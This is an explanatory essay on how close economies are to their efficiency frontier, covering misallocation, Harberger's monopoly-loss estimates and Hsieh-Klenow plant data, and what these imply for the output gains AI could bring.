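# How close the world economy is to its efficiency frontier, and how much AI could add

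## What an efficiency frontier is and the ways output can rise

An economy's efficiency frontier is the most it could produce with the knowledge it has and its inputs, which are labour, machines, buildings, land, energy and materials. Economists can use the frontier to divide a question like "how much richer could this country be?" into how far the country's current output is below its frontier and how quickly the frontier moves outward.

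The division matters for artificial intelligence because of an argument that even very capable AI has little left to improve, since competition has already put labour, capital and materials close to their best uses. Whether that follows depends on what "efficient" means, and economists use the word in more than one sense.

A small example can illustrate most of the senses. Farm A and Farm B grow the same grain and share 100 workers. L workers harvest 20√L tonnes on Farm A and 10√L tonnes on Farm B. The square root represents crowding. Each farm has a fixed amount of land, so each additional worker adds to the harvest, but less than the one before. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product. For labour, this is about 10/√L tonnes per worker on Farm A and 5/√L on Farm B.

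### Where to put 100 workers

Sending all 100 workers to Farm A, the better farm, yields 200 tonnes. But the hundredth worker there adds only about one tonne, while a single worker on the empty Farm B would harvest ten. Moving workers to Farm B raises the total until the marginal products are equal. The marginal product is 10/√L on Farm A and 5/√L on Farm B, so they are equal when Farm A has four times as many workers, which means 80 on Farm A and 20 on Farm B. The harvest is then 223.6 tonnes, and one more worker on either farm would add about 1.12 tonnes.

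At that split the economy has allocative efficiency, meaning nobody could raise the value of output by moving an input elsewhere. Misallocation is the output lost when inputs are not in their most valuable uses. Restuccia and Rogerson (2017), in *The Causes and Costs of Misallocation*, explain that in general output is highest when the marginal products of labour and capital are the same across all producers in operation. When firms make different goods, their output can't be compared in tonnes, so the test has to use the value each firm adds. Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *Productivity and Misallocation*, look for differences in revenue productivity, which is a firm's productivity multiplied by the price of its product.

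With 70 workers on Farm A and 30 on Farm B, the harvest is 222.1 tonnes, less than one percent below the maximum. Even a 50/50 split, which ignores the difference between the farms, gives 212.1 tonnes, about five percent below it. Small errors reduce output only slightly because the two farms' marginal products are equal at the best split. Moving the first worker from Farm A to Farm B lowers Farm A's harvest by about 1.12 tonnes and raises Farm B's by almost as much. The gap between the marginal products widens as more workers are misplaced, so the loss is 1.5 tonnes with ten misplaced workers, 5.4 with twenty and 11.5 with thirty.

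Those small numbers are a poor guide to the real world because they depend on how fast crowding sets in. Restuccia (2018), in *Misallocation and Aggregate Productivity across Time and Space*, uses a general form of the same production function, in which output equals productivity times labour raised to a power between zero and one. The power is one half for the farms. If it were 0.8, crowding would reduce output less, the best split would be 97 to 3, and the even split would lose 14 percent of output. Hsieh and Klenow estimate a still larger possible productivity gain, 43 percent, for American manufacturing in 1997.

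Output also depends on which farms operate. Closing Farm B and sending everyone to Farm A reduces the harvest by 23.6 tonnes. If Farm B's overheads (a manager, a barn, a road) use up more than that, the economy does better without it. Restuccia and Rogerson treat this choice as a separate channel called selection, though they regard it as a special case of misallocation.

### The rules matter too

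Now suppose the government takes half of Farm A's harvest and none of Farm B's, and the two farmers compete for workers at a common wage. Farmer A hires until the half he keeps of an extra worker's output equals the wage. His after-tax marginal product is 5/√L, the same as Farmer B's, so the workers split 50/50 and output is 212.1 tonnes. Neither farmer could earn more by hiring differently. The marginal product on Farm A is 1.41 tonnes, while the wage is 0.71 tonnes. Economists call this gap between the value of an input's marginal product and the input's price a wedge.

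Restuccia uses an output tax like this to represent all kinds of rules and frictions, many of which are not in any tax code. The damage comes from treating the farms differently. A tax of one half on both farms would halve the wage but leave the 80/20 split unchanged.

The taxed economy is efficient if one takes the tax as given, but it falls five percent short under the usual definition, which takes only inputs and knowledge as given. The position of a frontier depends on what the analyst treats as fixed, so two people can disagree about how close an economy is to its frontier simply because they hold different things fixed. A border has the same effect as the tax. Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, observes that the migration that had moved workers towards scarce labour and high wages in the nineteenth century was largely shut off in the twentieth. If the two farms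 are in different countries with 50 workers each, and workers cannot move between them, the most they can produce is 212.1 tonnes.

Some obstacles, though, are real costs that no change of rules would remove. Going from 70/30 to 80/20 gains 1.5 tonnes. If each of the ten movers needs new housing worth 0.2 tonnes, or 2 tonnes in all, and the gain lasts only a season, they should stay where they are. Restuccia and Rogerson therefore caution that unequal marginal products do not prove waste. Firms may face adjustment costs, or may have chosen their inputs before learning how the year would turn out.

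### Four routes to more output

Now suppose Farmer B learns Farmer A's method. Both farms then produce 20√L, the best split of workers is 50/50, and the harvest is 282.8 tonnes. About 45 of the 59 extra tonnes would come even if no workers moved. The gain requires no new discovery, because Farmer A was already using the better method. Strictly, then, the frontier for this economy was 282.8 tonnes from the start, and even with its workers perfectly allocated it was producing only 79 percent of that.

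Farm B lacked technical efficiency, which a producer has when it gets the most output that known methods allow from its inputs. The OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for statistical offices, describes gains in technical efficiency as a movement towards "best practice". The measurement of gaps in efficiency goes back to the economist Michael Farrell, who developed a rigorous analysis of business efficiency in 1957, according to *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004). Technical efficiency is usually measured as a ratio, and *Performance* (ten Raa, 2019) calculates it by dividing a weaker firm's output per unit of input by a stronger firm's. A firm at 80 percent could produce 25 percent more by copying the stronger one. Farm B is at 50 percent, because it gets half of what Farmer A's method would give with the same workers.

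That calculation assumes the gap comes from the method. If Farm B has worse soil instead, there's nothing to copy and the frontier drops back to 223.6. Figures on workers and harvests alone aren't enough to tell which is the case, and all measurements of technical efficiency face this problem.

The other two changes raise the most the farms can produce. With 200 workers and the old methods, the two farms can produce at most 316.2 tonnes. Output rises by 41 percent, but output per worker falls from 2.24 to 1.58 tonnes because the amount of land is the same. If instead the original 100 workers get new methods that make both farms twice as productive, the harvest is 447.2 tonnes. Economists call this a frontier shift, meaning that new knowledge or technology raises the most an economy could produce.

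| Route | What changes | Workers on A / B | Output (tonnes) | Against 223.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An even split, old methods | 50 / 50 | 212.1 | −5% |
| Better placement | Workers move to the best split | 80 / 20 | 223.6 | – |
| Better practice | Farmer B adopts Farmer A's method | 50 / 50 | 282.8 | +26% |
| More inputs | 200 workers, old methods | 160 / 40 | 316.2 | +41% |
| New methods | Both farms twice as productive | 80 / 20 | 447.2 | +100% |

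If an economy is near its frontier, better placement and better practice can add little output, but there is still ample room for gains from more inputs and new methods. AI could plausibly work through any of the four. Software that matches lorries to loads improves placement, a tool that coaches weaker staff improves practice, a machine that does a worker's job in effect adds a worker, and a system that discovers a hardier crop gives every farmer a new method. Evidence that markets allocate well is relevant only to the gains from placement.

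Real economies produce many goods, so the frontier is a curve along which making more of one good means making less of another. To measure an economy's distance from the frontier as a single number, economists calculate the proportion by which it could scale up all its goods at once. Ten Raa traces this approach to a 1951 paper by Gérard Debreu and points out that it assumes the existing mix of goods is right.

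### How economists measure it

Nobody can observe a frontier directly, so economists mostly work with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a part of its methods handbook, calculates its growth with a formula due to the economist Robert Solow:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

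The shares are each input's share of income, and they are the right weights if markets are competitive, so that each input is paid the value of its marginal product, and if doubling every input doubles output. On the farms, half the harvest goes to the workers and half to the land. Doubling the workforce raises output by exactly the amount labour's half share accounts for, so TFP does not change. Moving from the even split to the best one raises TFP by 5.4 percent, copying the better method raises it by a further 26 percent, and doubling the productivity of both farms doubles it.

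Three of the four routes therefore show up together in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of inputs, and the OECD manual warns that it also includes changes in how fully firms use their capacity, learning on the job and all kinds of measurement error. A ten percent rise in a country's TFP may come from a new invention or from closing its worst factories.

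Output is also hard to measure. For a whole economy it usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. According to *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, statisticians designed GDP to track economic activity, and Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national accounting, warned against judging a nation's welfare by its income. GDP barely counts free services. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) made American users of AI chatbots hypothetical offers of a random sum between $1 and $500 to give them up for a month. They valued the benefit to users at $172 billion a year in March 2026, about twelve times an estimate of worldwide consumer spending on such tools. Nguyen, in the online tracker *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the July figure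 at $183 billion. The exact sum is unreliable, because the offers were hypothetical and a minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the total (the average user wanted $124.50 in March, the median user about $11). Still, the gap between benefit and spending is large enough that AI could make people noticeably better off while GDP hardly moved.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in output's growth rate. Lucas complained that even sophisticated discussions of growth confused the two. His example is an inefficiency that costs an economy five percent of its output, which he considered enormous. Removing it over ten years would raise growth by half a percentage point a year for that decade, after which growth would return to its old rate. Moving the farm workers from the even split to the best one is an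 improvement of almost exactly this size.

Better practice is also a level effect, since Farmer B has nothing more to copy after catching up. A single new method is a level effect too. If it doubles the productivity of both farms, the harvest rises to 447.2 tonnes and stays there. For a growth effect, people have to keep finding new methods, and find them faster than before. In the standard model that Lucas reviews, output per head grows in the long run at the rate of technical change divided by labour's share of income. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the extra capital that better methods make worth building. For the United States between 1909 and 1957, Lucas uses technical change of 1.05 percent a year and a labour share of three quarters, which gives growth of 1.4 percent a year. The savings rate isn't in the formula, so a country that saves more ends up richer but doesn't grow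 any faster in the long run. Writing shortly before most centrally planned economies collapsed, Lucas saw no paradox, on this account, in the fact that they allocated their resources terribly and grew about as fast as market economies.

An AI that only allocated inputs better could therefore have at most a level effect, however capable it was, while one that kept speeding up discovery could have a growth effect.

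Misallocation and technology are harder to separate in practice than in the model. A farmer who loses half of every extra tonne to a tax has less reason to look for a better method, so the tax that misplaces workers also holds back technology. Hsieh and Klenow call this the dynamic effect of misallocation, and Restuccia and Rogerson think it is significant and neglected. If they are right, abolishing the tax on Farm A would eventually raise output by more than the 5.4 percent gained from moving thirty workers.

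## The argument that little room is left, premise by premise

The argument that even very capable AI has little left to improve has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People looking for profit remove any waste they know about.
2. The waste that remains costs little.
3. AI would raise output mainly by removing waste.
4. So AI can add little to output.

No economist seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from different people, most of whom were not writing about AI.

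The argument above most closely resembles one about the value of economists, which Olson (1996) pieced together from several branches of economics in order to attack it. His title, *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk*, refers to an old joke in which a professor stops a younger colleague from picking up a $100 bill, because somebody would already have taken it if it were real. Olson found the same reasoning in research on stock markets, unemployment, monopoly and politics, where some economists assume that voters and interest groups bargain until they have found every deal that would benefit them all. If this is right, an economy can't be far from its potential, and even the best economic advice can improve it only a little. The argument above applies this reasoning to AI instead of economists.

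Many writers have argued that profit-seeking removes waste. *Do Market Economies Allocate Resources Optimally?* (Murphey, 1999) quotes several, including the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that competition gives consumers the best satisfaction they can attain. The blog From the New World applies a similar idea to AI research. It expects diminishing returns there, but concedes that the market judges better than any article whether easy gains remain.

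The main support for the claim that the remaining waste is small is Arnold Harberger's 1954 estimate that monopoly cost the United States less than a tenth of one percent of its national income. *The Social Cost of Corporate Monopoly Profits* (Villard, 1957) added the harm from a less equal distribution of income and still found the total insignificant.

People who argue that little room is left usually leave the premise about how AI would raise output unstated. Sceptics who write about AI tend to argue from bottlenecks instead. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post, compares the economy to a car in which some parts could handle 300 miles an hour and others could not. Software spending is about 2 percent of the US economy, so making all software free would raise output by a limited amount. This reasoning applies equally to an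 economy full of waste, so it doesn't support the argument from efficient markets.

### The theorem behind the first premise

The best support for the idea that markets remove waste is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the 1950s. Under certain conditions, a competitive economy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are strict:

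- Every buyer and seller takes prices as given, so nobody has the power to set them.
- Everyone knows the quality of what they buy and sell.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.
- There is a market for everything people care about, including insurance against every risk.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement of production and consumption would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. At today's prices, Anna's new goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes, since anyone who could be just as well off for less would have done that and spent the difference on something more. So at these prices, the goods in the new arrangement are worth more in total than everything the economy produces now. But firms have already chosen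 the production that is worth most at these prices, so the new arrangement is impossible.

The proof uses each condition. If Anna wants clean air and nobody sells it, she could prefer another arrangement that costs no more than her present one. If a firm can push up its price by producing less, it will not choose the production worth most at given prices. The last step also compares only methods that firms already have, which matters a great deal for AI.

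Pareto efficiency is a weaker property than it sounds. An economy in which one person owns the entire harvest is Pareto efficient, because feeding anybody else would make the owner worse off. An economy whose people all prefer long holidays can be Pareto efficient with half the output of its neighbour. Murphey, who favours markets, objects to calling the market's allocation "optimal". He argues that only people can judge what is best, and that no consumer is judging the allocation of the whole economy when buying bread. He accepts what markets produce because it comes from voluntary exchange.

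### Waste that nobody can profit from removing

Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. Stopping the smoke would cost the factory $100 and save the laundry $300, yet the factory's owner has no reason to do it. The standard reply, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, is that the laundry can pay the factory $200 to stop, leaving each $100 better off. That works when bargaining is easy. If the smoke instead bothers ten thousand households, somebody has to find them all, learn what clean air is worth to each and deal with those who would rather let their neighbours pay.

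Some economists answer that bargaining is a real cost, so leaving the smoke alone is efficient whenever a deal would cost more than it gained. Olson pointed out that every existing arrangement is then efficient, since people would otherwise have changed it, and that both free markets and heavy government intervention are the best of all possible worlds. This definition also defeats the argument that AI has little room to add output, because a technology that made bargaining cheaper could raise output a lot in an economy that was already "efficient" in this sense.

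Missing markets cause a similar problem. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, points out that people cannot insure many of their most important risks. Someone who would be far more productive in a new trade may stay in the old one because no insurer will cover the risk that the new trade disappears. An insurer that offered this cover would attract the applicants most at risk and would probably lose money on them.

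#### Hidden information

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that markets generally don't do as well as possible given what people know. Even a government that knows no more than private traders could usually find taxes and subsidies that make everyone better off. Economists say such a market is not even "constrained" Pareto efficient.

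When one person's actions change a price, they normally do no overall harm, because one side gains what the other loses. This no longer holds when information is hidden. Stiglitz gives the example of employers who can't tell good job applicants from bad ones, and so pay everyone a wage based on average ability. If cheaper alcohol led less able people to turn up for work less often, the average quality of applicants would rise and every employer would gain, but drinkers and brewers wouldn't take that gain into account. Stiglitz finds that employers would gain enough for a tax on them to more than pay for a subsidy on alcohol.

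To test for waste of this kind, Greenwald and Stiglitz start with an economy that has no taxes and imagine a tiny tax on one good. The government pays each household just enough to leave it as well off as before. If money is left over, the original economy was not efficient. The money left over, per unit of tax, is

the rise in firms' profits − the rise in the income households need to stay as well off

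where both terms count only the effects of things that individuals take as given, such as the average quality of applicants or the rate of accidents. The difference is zero only if the tax does not change those things or the two terms happen to cancel. (If it is negative, a small subsidy will do what the tax could not.) So nearly every real economy fails the test.

Defenders of markets reply that a little hidden information may do only a little damage. Stiglitz answers that nobody can be sure, because in some models even tiny costs of searching for a better price let sellers charge as much as a monopolist. Defenders also argue that private firms can do anything a government can. But an insurer that wanted to make smoking more expensive could not stop its customers from buying cigarettes elsewhere, whereas a government can tax every packet.

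The theorem still gives no estimate of how much output is lost, and using it would take a lot of knowledge. In their paper, Greenwald and Stiglitz use alcohol as an example of something to tax, because drinkers who are partly insured drive with too little care. But whether a government should tax or subsidise alcohol depends on facts about drivers and job applicants, which Greenwald and Stiglitz think are observable in principle. The theorem removes the presumption that markets are efficient, but it doesn't show that they are far from efficient.

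#### The cost of finding out

The economist Friedrich Hayek saw prices as a way of gathering knowledge scattered among millions of people. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed why prices can't gather all of it when knowledge is costly. In their model, traders can pay to learn about an asset's future return, or they can watch the price and guess what others have learned. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay, but then the price would reveal nothing and a single trader could profit by paying. The market settles where the two strategies are equally attractive, and this happens only if prices are somewhat wrong.

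The model has an exact formula for how wrong. When some traders pay for information and others do not,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² is the share of the variation in the private information that the price reveals, c is the cost of the information, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variation in the asset's return that the information predicts divided by the variation that it does not. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, the price misses 10.5 percent of the information. Halving the cost cuts this to 5.1 percent.

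This is a fairly mild objection to the claim that profit-seekers remove waste. They remove it only until further searching is no longer worth the cost. AI may well lower that cost, which would make more of the remaining waste worth finding.

#### Barriers and habits

Some waste survives even though everyone can see it. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn many times as much, and Olson notes that migrants would still want to go if the rich country kept half of the gain. No employer can capture this gain, because employers cannot buy changes to immigration law. Economists who extend bargaining to politics would expect governments to make the deal themselves. Olson replies that the enormous income differences across borders such as the one between North and South Korea would be very strange if politics removed waste as reliably as markets are supposed to.

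However, barriers like these do not help the case for large gains from AI. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, an online review of an essay by Dourado, an economist, finds that the biggest obstacles to productivity in some of the largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social. Better technology alone can't remove them, so the more of them there are, the less one should expect AI to transform the economy soon. This sceptical argument starts from the premise that the economy is inefficient, which is the opposite of the premise behind the argument from efficient markets.

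There is also evidence that firms overlook savings that need nobody's permission. Stiglitz observes that outsiders can check a company's tax choices against the tax code more easily than they can tell whether General Motors builds its cars efficiently. For decades many American companies paid dividends when buying back their own shares would have given shareholders the same money with less tax. Stiglitz concedes that the reason is unclear, since managers may have been irrational or may have believed that shareholders were. The extra tax also moved money to the government without destroying any output. Still, the practice is hard to reconcile with the belief that profit-seekers never pass up gains they know about.

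Stiglitz regards mass unemployment as the strongest evidence against the competitive model. In the Great Depression, millions of people who wanted work could not find any, and bargaining with employers did not remove the waste. Some economists reply that the unemployed have chosen leisure, which Stiglitz finds hard to take seriously. Profit-seeking seems to remove waste well when one person can spot it, fix it cheaply and keep the gain, but a great deal of waste does not meet those conditions.

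### Why small distortions cost so little

The second premise is about size, which is usually measured with the Harberger triangle. The French engineer Jules Dupuit had worked out the idea by 1844, but it is named after Harberger because he did so much to quantify it.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and people buy 1,000 a year at that price. A monopolist then raises the price to $11, a 10 percent wedge between price and cost. If the elasticity of demand is 1, so that a one percent rise in price cuts sales by about one percent, people buy 100 fewer. The buyers who drop out valued the product between $10 and $11, or $10.50 on average. The labour and materials that went into those 100 units now make other things worth $10 each. So the economy loses 50 cents on each of the 100 units, or $50 in total, which is 0.5 percent of the original $10,000 in sales.

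At a price of $12 the wedge is 20 percent. Sales fall by 200 units and the average loss is $1, so the total is $200, or 2 percent of sales. Doubling the wedge makes the loss four times as big, because it doubles both the number of lost sales and the average loss on each. On a graph of price against quantity the loss is a triangle, with the wedge as its height and the lost sales as its base, which is why the formula has a half in it:

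loss as a share of sales = ½ × elasticity × wedge²

At $11 the monopolist's remaining 900 customers together pay an extra $900. The triangle leaves this out because the money moves from customers to the firm's owners without reducing output. This transfer is 18 times the loss the triangle measures, which may be one reason monopoly looks so much more harmful than the formula implies.

The triangles are small only if the wedges are small, because the loss grows with the square of the wedge. Raising a wedge from zero to 1 percent costs 0.005 percent of sales, while raising it from 20 to 21 percent costs 0.205 percent, about forty times as much.

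### How Harberger got a tenth of one percent

In *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted 2009), Harberger needed to know how far prices were above cost, but accounts don't show the cost of making one more unit. So he assumed that each industry's cost per unit was roughly constant in the long run, which makes the cost of one more unit equal to the average cost. In a perfectly allocated economy, every industry would then earn the same rate of return on its capital. An industry with a higher return has too few resources and charges too much, and one with a lower return has too many.

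He averaged the profit rate of each of 73 manufacturing industries over 1924 to 1928, a period of stable prices. The data covered 2,046 corporations with about 45 percent of manufacturing's sales and capital. For each industry he calculated the profit above or below what the average return would have given, and divided it by sales to get the wedge. He set the elasticity at 1, which he thought was about as high as was reasonable, because buyers were choosing between broad groups of products, not rival brands.

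Equalising the returns would have meant moving about $1.2 billion of resources, or 4 percent of those in manufacturing and 1.5 percent of those in the whole economy. The gain would have been $59 million, less than a tenth of one percent of national income. Even if each dollar moved had produced ten cents more, output would have risen by only 0.15 percent.

Harberger then looked for reasons why the figure might be too low. Some companies counted patents and goodwill as capital, which lowered their reported profit rates. Correcting this in the eight industries where it mattered raised the loss to $81 million, just over a tenth of one percent. To isolate monopoly, he assumed that it accounted for at most a third of manufacturing profits and assigned those profits to the most profitable industries first. This makes the estimated loss as large as possible, because the loss rises with the square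 of the price distortion. The result was no more than a thirteenth of one percent, or about $1.40 per American at the time. He wrote that he was "amazed at this result".

Economists who extended the method to tariffs also found trivial costs, according to *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. But others got very different numbers for monopoly. Kamerschen's doctoral thesis, *An Estimation of the "Welfare Losses" from Monopoly in the American Economy*, put the cost at roughly 6 percent of national income.

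### What the triangle leaves out

Harberger measured differences between industries, so his estimate leaves out differences within them. He acknowledged this but concluded from an example that the bias was small. If three equal parts of an industry have wedges of 10, 20 and 30 percent, the average wedge of 20 percent gives an estimated loss of 2 percent of sales, while the true loss is 2⅓ percent. The bias is larger if half of an industry charges 20 percent too much and the other half 20 percent too little. The average wedge is then zero, and so is the estimated loss, but applying the formula to each firm gives a loss of 2 percent.

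The elasticity is also higher within an industry. An elasticity of 1 makes sense between cigarettes and shoes, but buyers switch much more easily between two brands of shoe. With an elasticity of 3, a 20 percent wedge costs 6 percent of sales. This partly explains why Hsieh and Klenow's estimate of 43 percent for American manufacturing, which compares individual plants, is hundreds of times larger than Harberger's figure. It doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, since plant data have their own problems.

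The triangle also assumes that a monopolist makes its product as cheaply as possible. The economist James Schmitz found otherwise in industries that lost their monopoly or tariff protection. According to Schmitz's abstract, reproduced on the blog Anti-Dismal (2012), productivity soared at every factory once the monopoly had gone, and often doubled within a few years. The wasted inputs were worth as much as 20 to 30 percent of the value the industry added. Those industries had strong monopolies, so one can't apply the figure to the whole economy. But it measures a loss of technical efficiency, which Harberger's method was not built to detect.

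He explicitly excluded tariffs, excise taxes, subsidies, trade-union practices and farm policy from his estimate. In 1959 he put the cost of several kinds of misallocation in Chile at 15 percent. So his work supports only the narrow claim that unequal profit rates between American industries in the 1920s cost very little. The second premise requires the much broader claim that all remaining waste is small, and the evidence for that is poor.

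### From "well allocated" to "hard to improve"

Even if the first two premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without the third. In the two-farm example, the harvest doubled when both farms became twice as productive, although the workers were already divided between them in the best way.

The welfare theorem does not rule out gains of that kind. The last step of its proof relies on firms having chosen the best production from the methods available, which did not include a newly invented method. Stiglitz raises this as a separate objection to the theorem, because its model treats technology as fixed or as changing for reasons outside the model. Mises, too, limited his claim about competition to what consumers can attain "under a given state of economic data", and a new technology changes those data.

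The comparison with economists fails here because AI can also add inputs and new methods. Most economic advice is about making better use of what a country already has, so Olson had to dispute the premises about waste to avoid the conclusion about economists.

The argument depends on "waste" having a broad meaning in the third premise and a narrow one in the second. If waste includes every undiscovered method, the third premise is true, because AI could by definition help only by removing waste. But the second premise then becomes absurd, because the waste remaining in the economy would include every invention of the next thousand years.

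The joke about the $100 bill applies at most to inventions that today's AI could make. Someone defending the argument might say that if AI could make something valuable, firms would already be using it to do so, but in December 2026 a company cannot profit from what a model will be able to do in 2030, except by investing in it. In the discussion below the online essay *Four Ways Learning Econ Makes People Dumber re Future AI*, a commenter who defends economists makes the related point that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while supply, demand and prices keep changing, and that economists are very familiar with growth.

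Even if markets allocate workers and machines well, welfare economics does not imply that they invent at the right speed. A firm pays the large cost of research once, however much it then sells, so research-heavy industries tend to have a few big firms with power over prices. That violates the theorem's first condition. Stiglitz adds that patent races can lead to too much research or too little, depending on the details.

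### The claim that survives

A weaker claim is correct. However clever an AI is, it cannot gain more from moving existing inputs around than the economy now loses by having them in the wrong places. The gain is also a level effect, so it would raise growth only while the reallocation lasted. Three of the estimates give very different ceilings:

| Estimate | What it covers | Most that removing the loss could add | Extra growth a year over ten years |
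|---|---|---|---|
| Harberger | Unequal profit rates between US manufacturing industries, 1924–28 | 0.1% of national income | 0.01 points |
| Kamerschen | US monopoly | 6% of national income | 0.6 points |
| Hsieh and Klenow | US manufacturing plants, 1997 | 43% of manufacturing productivity | 3.6 points, in manufacturing only |

Reallocation can hardly matter if Harberger's figure holds for the whole economy, but it could matter a good deal if losses inside industries are anywhere near the highest estimate.

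The ceiling also moves, because new technology changes where inputs are worth most. An allocation that was right last year can be wrong this year. For example, when Farmer B learns Farmer A's method, the 80/20 split of workers that used to be best produces five percent less than the new maximum. Harberger noted that his estimate included this kind of misallocation from ordinary growth as well as the effects of monopoly. If AI pushed the frontier out quickly, the misallocation of workers and machines would probably grow for a while, and reallocating them would be worth more than any estimate from a slower economy implies.

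## How much output is lost because resources sit in the wrong firms

Harberger estimated the loss from American monopoly at a tenth of one percent, while *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) estimated the possible gain for American manufacturing at 43 percent, about 400 times as much. Much of the research since then has tried to establish how much of the larger figure is real. That is hard because company accounts don't report marginal products, so economists have to infer them.

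In an example from Hsieh and Klenow, two firms have the same technology, but one has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays the high rates of informal lenders. The first buys too many machines and the second too few.

### From plant accounts to lost output

To measure such losses, they used accounts from about 40,000 Indian plants a year (1987–94), more than 160,000 American plants in each of five censuses (1977–97), and a survey of Chinese firms that grew from over 100,000 to over 200,000 between 1998 and 2005. For each one they took its value added (revenue minus the cost of materials), its wage bill and the book value of its capital. They needed three assumptions to turn these figures into marginal products:

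- Plants in the same narrow industry all follow the formula Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share in the matching American industry. Only A, the plant's productivity, differs.
- Each plant sells its own version of the product, and cutting its price by 1 percent raises its sales by about 3 percent. This number is the elasticity of substitution, σ.
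- Each plant maximises its profit.

Under these assumptions, revenue productivity should be the same in every plant in an industry. A more productive plant expands, which lowers its price until a bundle of inputs earns no more there than anywhere else. If one plant's revenue productivity is higher than its rivals', something must be stopping it from growing, and Hsieh and Klenow treat the whole difference as a wedge.

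Suppose two shoe factories use only labour. The large one has 80 workers and earns $8 million a year, or $100,000 per worker. The small one has 20 workers and earns $3.175 million, or about $159,000 per worker, so an economist using this method would conclude that something is keeping the small factory from hiring. The loss also depends on how many shoes each factory makes, which the accounts don't show, so the economist infers it from revenue. With an elasticity of 3, output is proportional to revenue to the power 1.5, so the large factory must make four times as many shoes as the small one. It also has four times as many workers, so the two are equally productive and should have 50 workers each. Moving 30 workers to the small factory would leave the total number of shoes unchanged, but buyers value the small factory's scarcer shoes more, so the industry's output, measured by that value,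 would rise by 7.1 percent.

With capital included, each plant has two wedges:

1 + τ_K = [α / (1 − α)] × wage bill / (0.10 × capital)

1 − τ_Y = [σ / (σ − 1)] × wage bill / [(1 − α) × value added]

The 0.10 is an assumed yearly cost of capital, 5 percent interest plus 5 percent depreciation. The capital wedge τ_K is high when a plant has little capital relative to its wage bill, as if it had to pay more than others to borrow. The output wedge τ_Y is high when wages are an unusually small share of the plant's value added, as if its sales were taxed.

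If productivity and revenue productivity follow a bell curve in logarithms, the loss has a simple formula:

loss in log TFP = ½ × σ × variance of log revenue productivity

This is Harberger's triangle with the variance in place of the squared wedge. For the shoe factories, weighted by their sales, it gives 6.7 percent, close to the exact 7.1 percent.

In India in 1994, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry had five times the revenue productivity of a plant at the 10th percentile. The ratio was 4.9 in China in 2005 and 3.3 in the United States in 1997. Equalising revenue productivity within every industry would have raised American manufacturing TFP by between 30 and 43 percent, depending on the year. The gain would have been far larger in China (86 to 115 percent) and India (100 to 128 percent).

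Hsieh and Klenow wrote that their exercise "heroically" ignores measurement error and mistakes in the model. Such errors would also make American plants look misallocated, so Hsieh and Klenow used the United States as a yardstick instead of taking these figures literally. China could have gained 87 percent in 2005 and the United States 43 percent in 1997, so moving China only to American efficiency would have raised its TFP by 1.87/1.43 − 1, or about 30 percent. Across the years, reaching "US efficiency" would raise TFP by 30–50 percent in China and 40–60 percent in India. Better allocation would also make new capital more profitable. If firms invested until its return fell back to the old level, India's 59 percent gain in TFP would become a 153 percent gain in output.

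They also linked some of the differences to policy. Chinese state-owned plants had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private ones, as though they were subsidized to stay open, and their share of all plants fell from 29 percent in 1998 to 8 percent in 2005. Better allocation raised China's TFP by about 2 percent a year over that period, perhaps a third of its total TFP growth. But ownership, age, size and region together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in revenue productivity in India and 10 percent in China. Most of the inferred wedges therefore have no known cause, which is one reason to suspect that some aren't real.

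The results also depend heavily on the elasticity. Most estimates range from 3 to 10. With an elasticity of 5 instead of 3, the gain from full equalisation is 184 percent instead of 87 percent in China, and 230 percent instead of 128 percent in India. Hsieh and Klenow show that an elasticity of 3 corresponds to a production function in which output rises with the square root of inputs, as on the two farms. This implies strong crowding, so 3 is a cautious choice.

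### Fifteen percent from markups

Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, studied only one wedge, the markup. Using estimates for publicly traded American companies, they calculated that eliminating markups would have raised TFP by about 15 percent in 2015, with a range of 10 to 25 percent depending on how one estimates markups. Harberger had earlier asked nearly the same question and estimated a tenth of one percent.

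Part of the difference comes from Harberger's use of industry data, which don't show the differences between rival companies and imply a lower elasticity. The rest arises because companies buy from one another. If a steelmaker, a parts maker and a carmaker each add a 20 percent markup, the price of the steel in the finished car is 73 percent above its cost, and losses grow with the square of that gap. Allowing for supply chains almost tripled the estimated loss.

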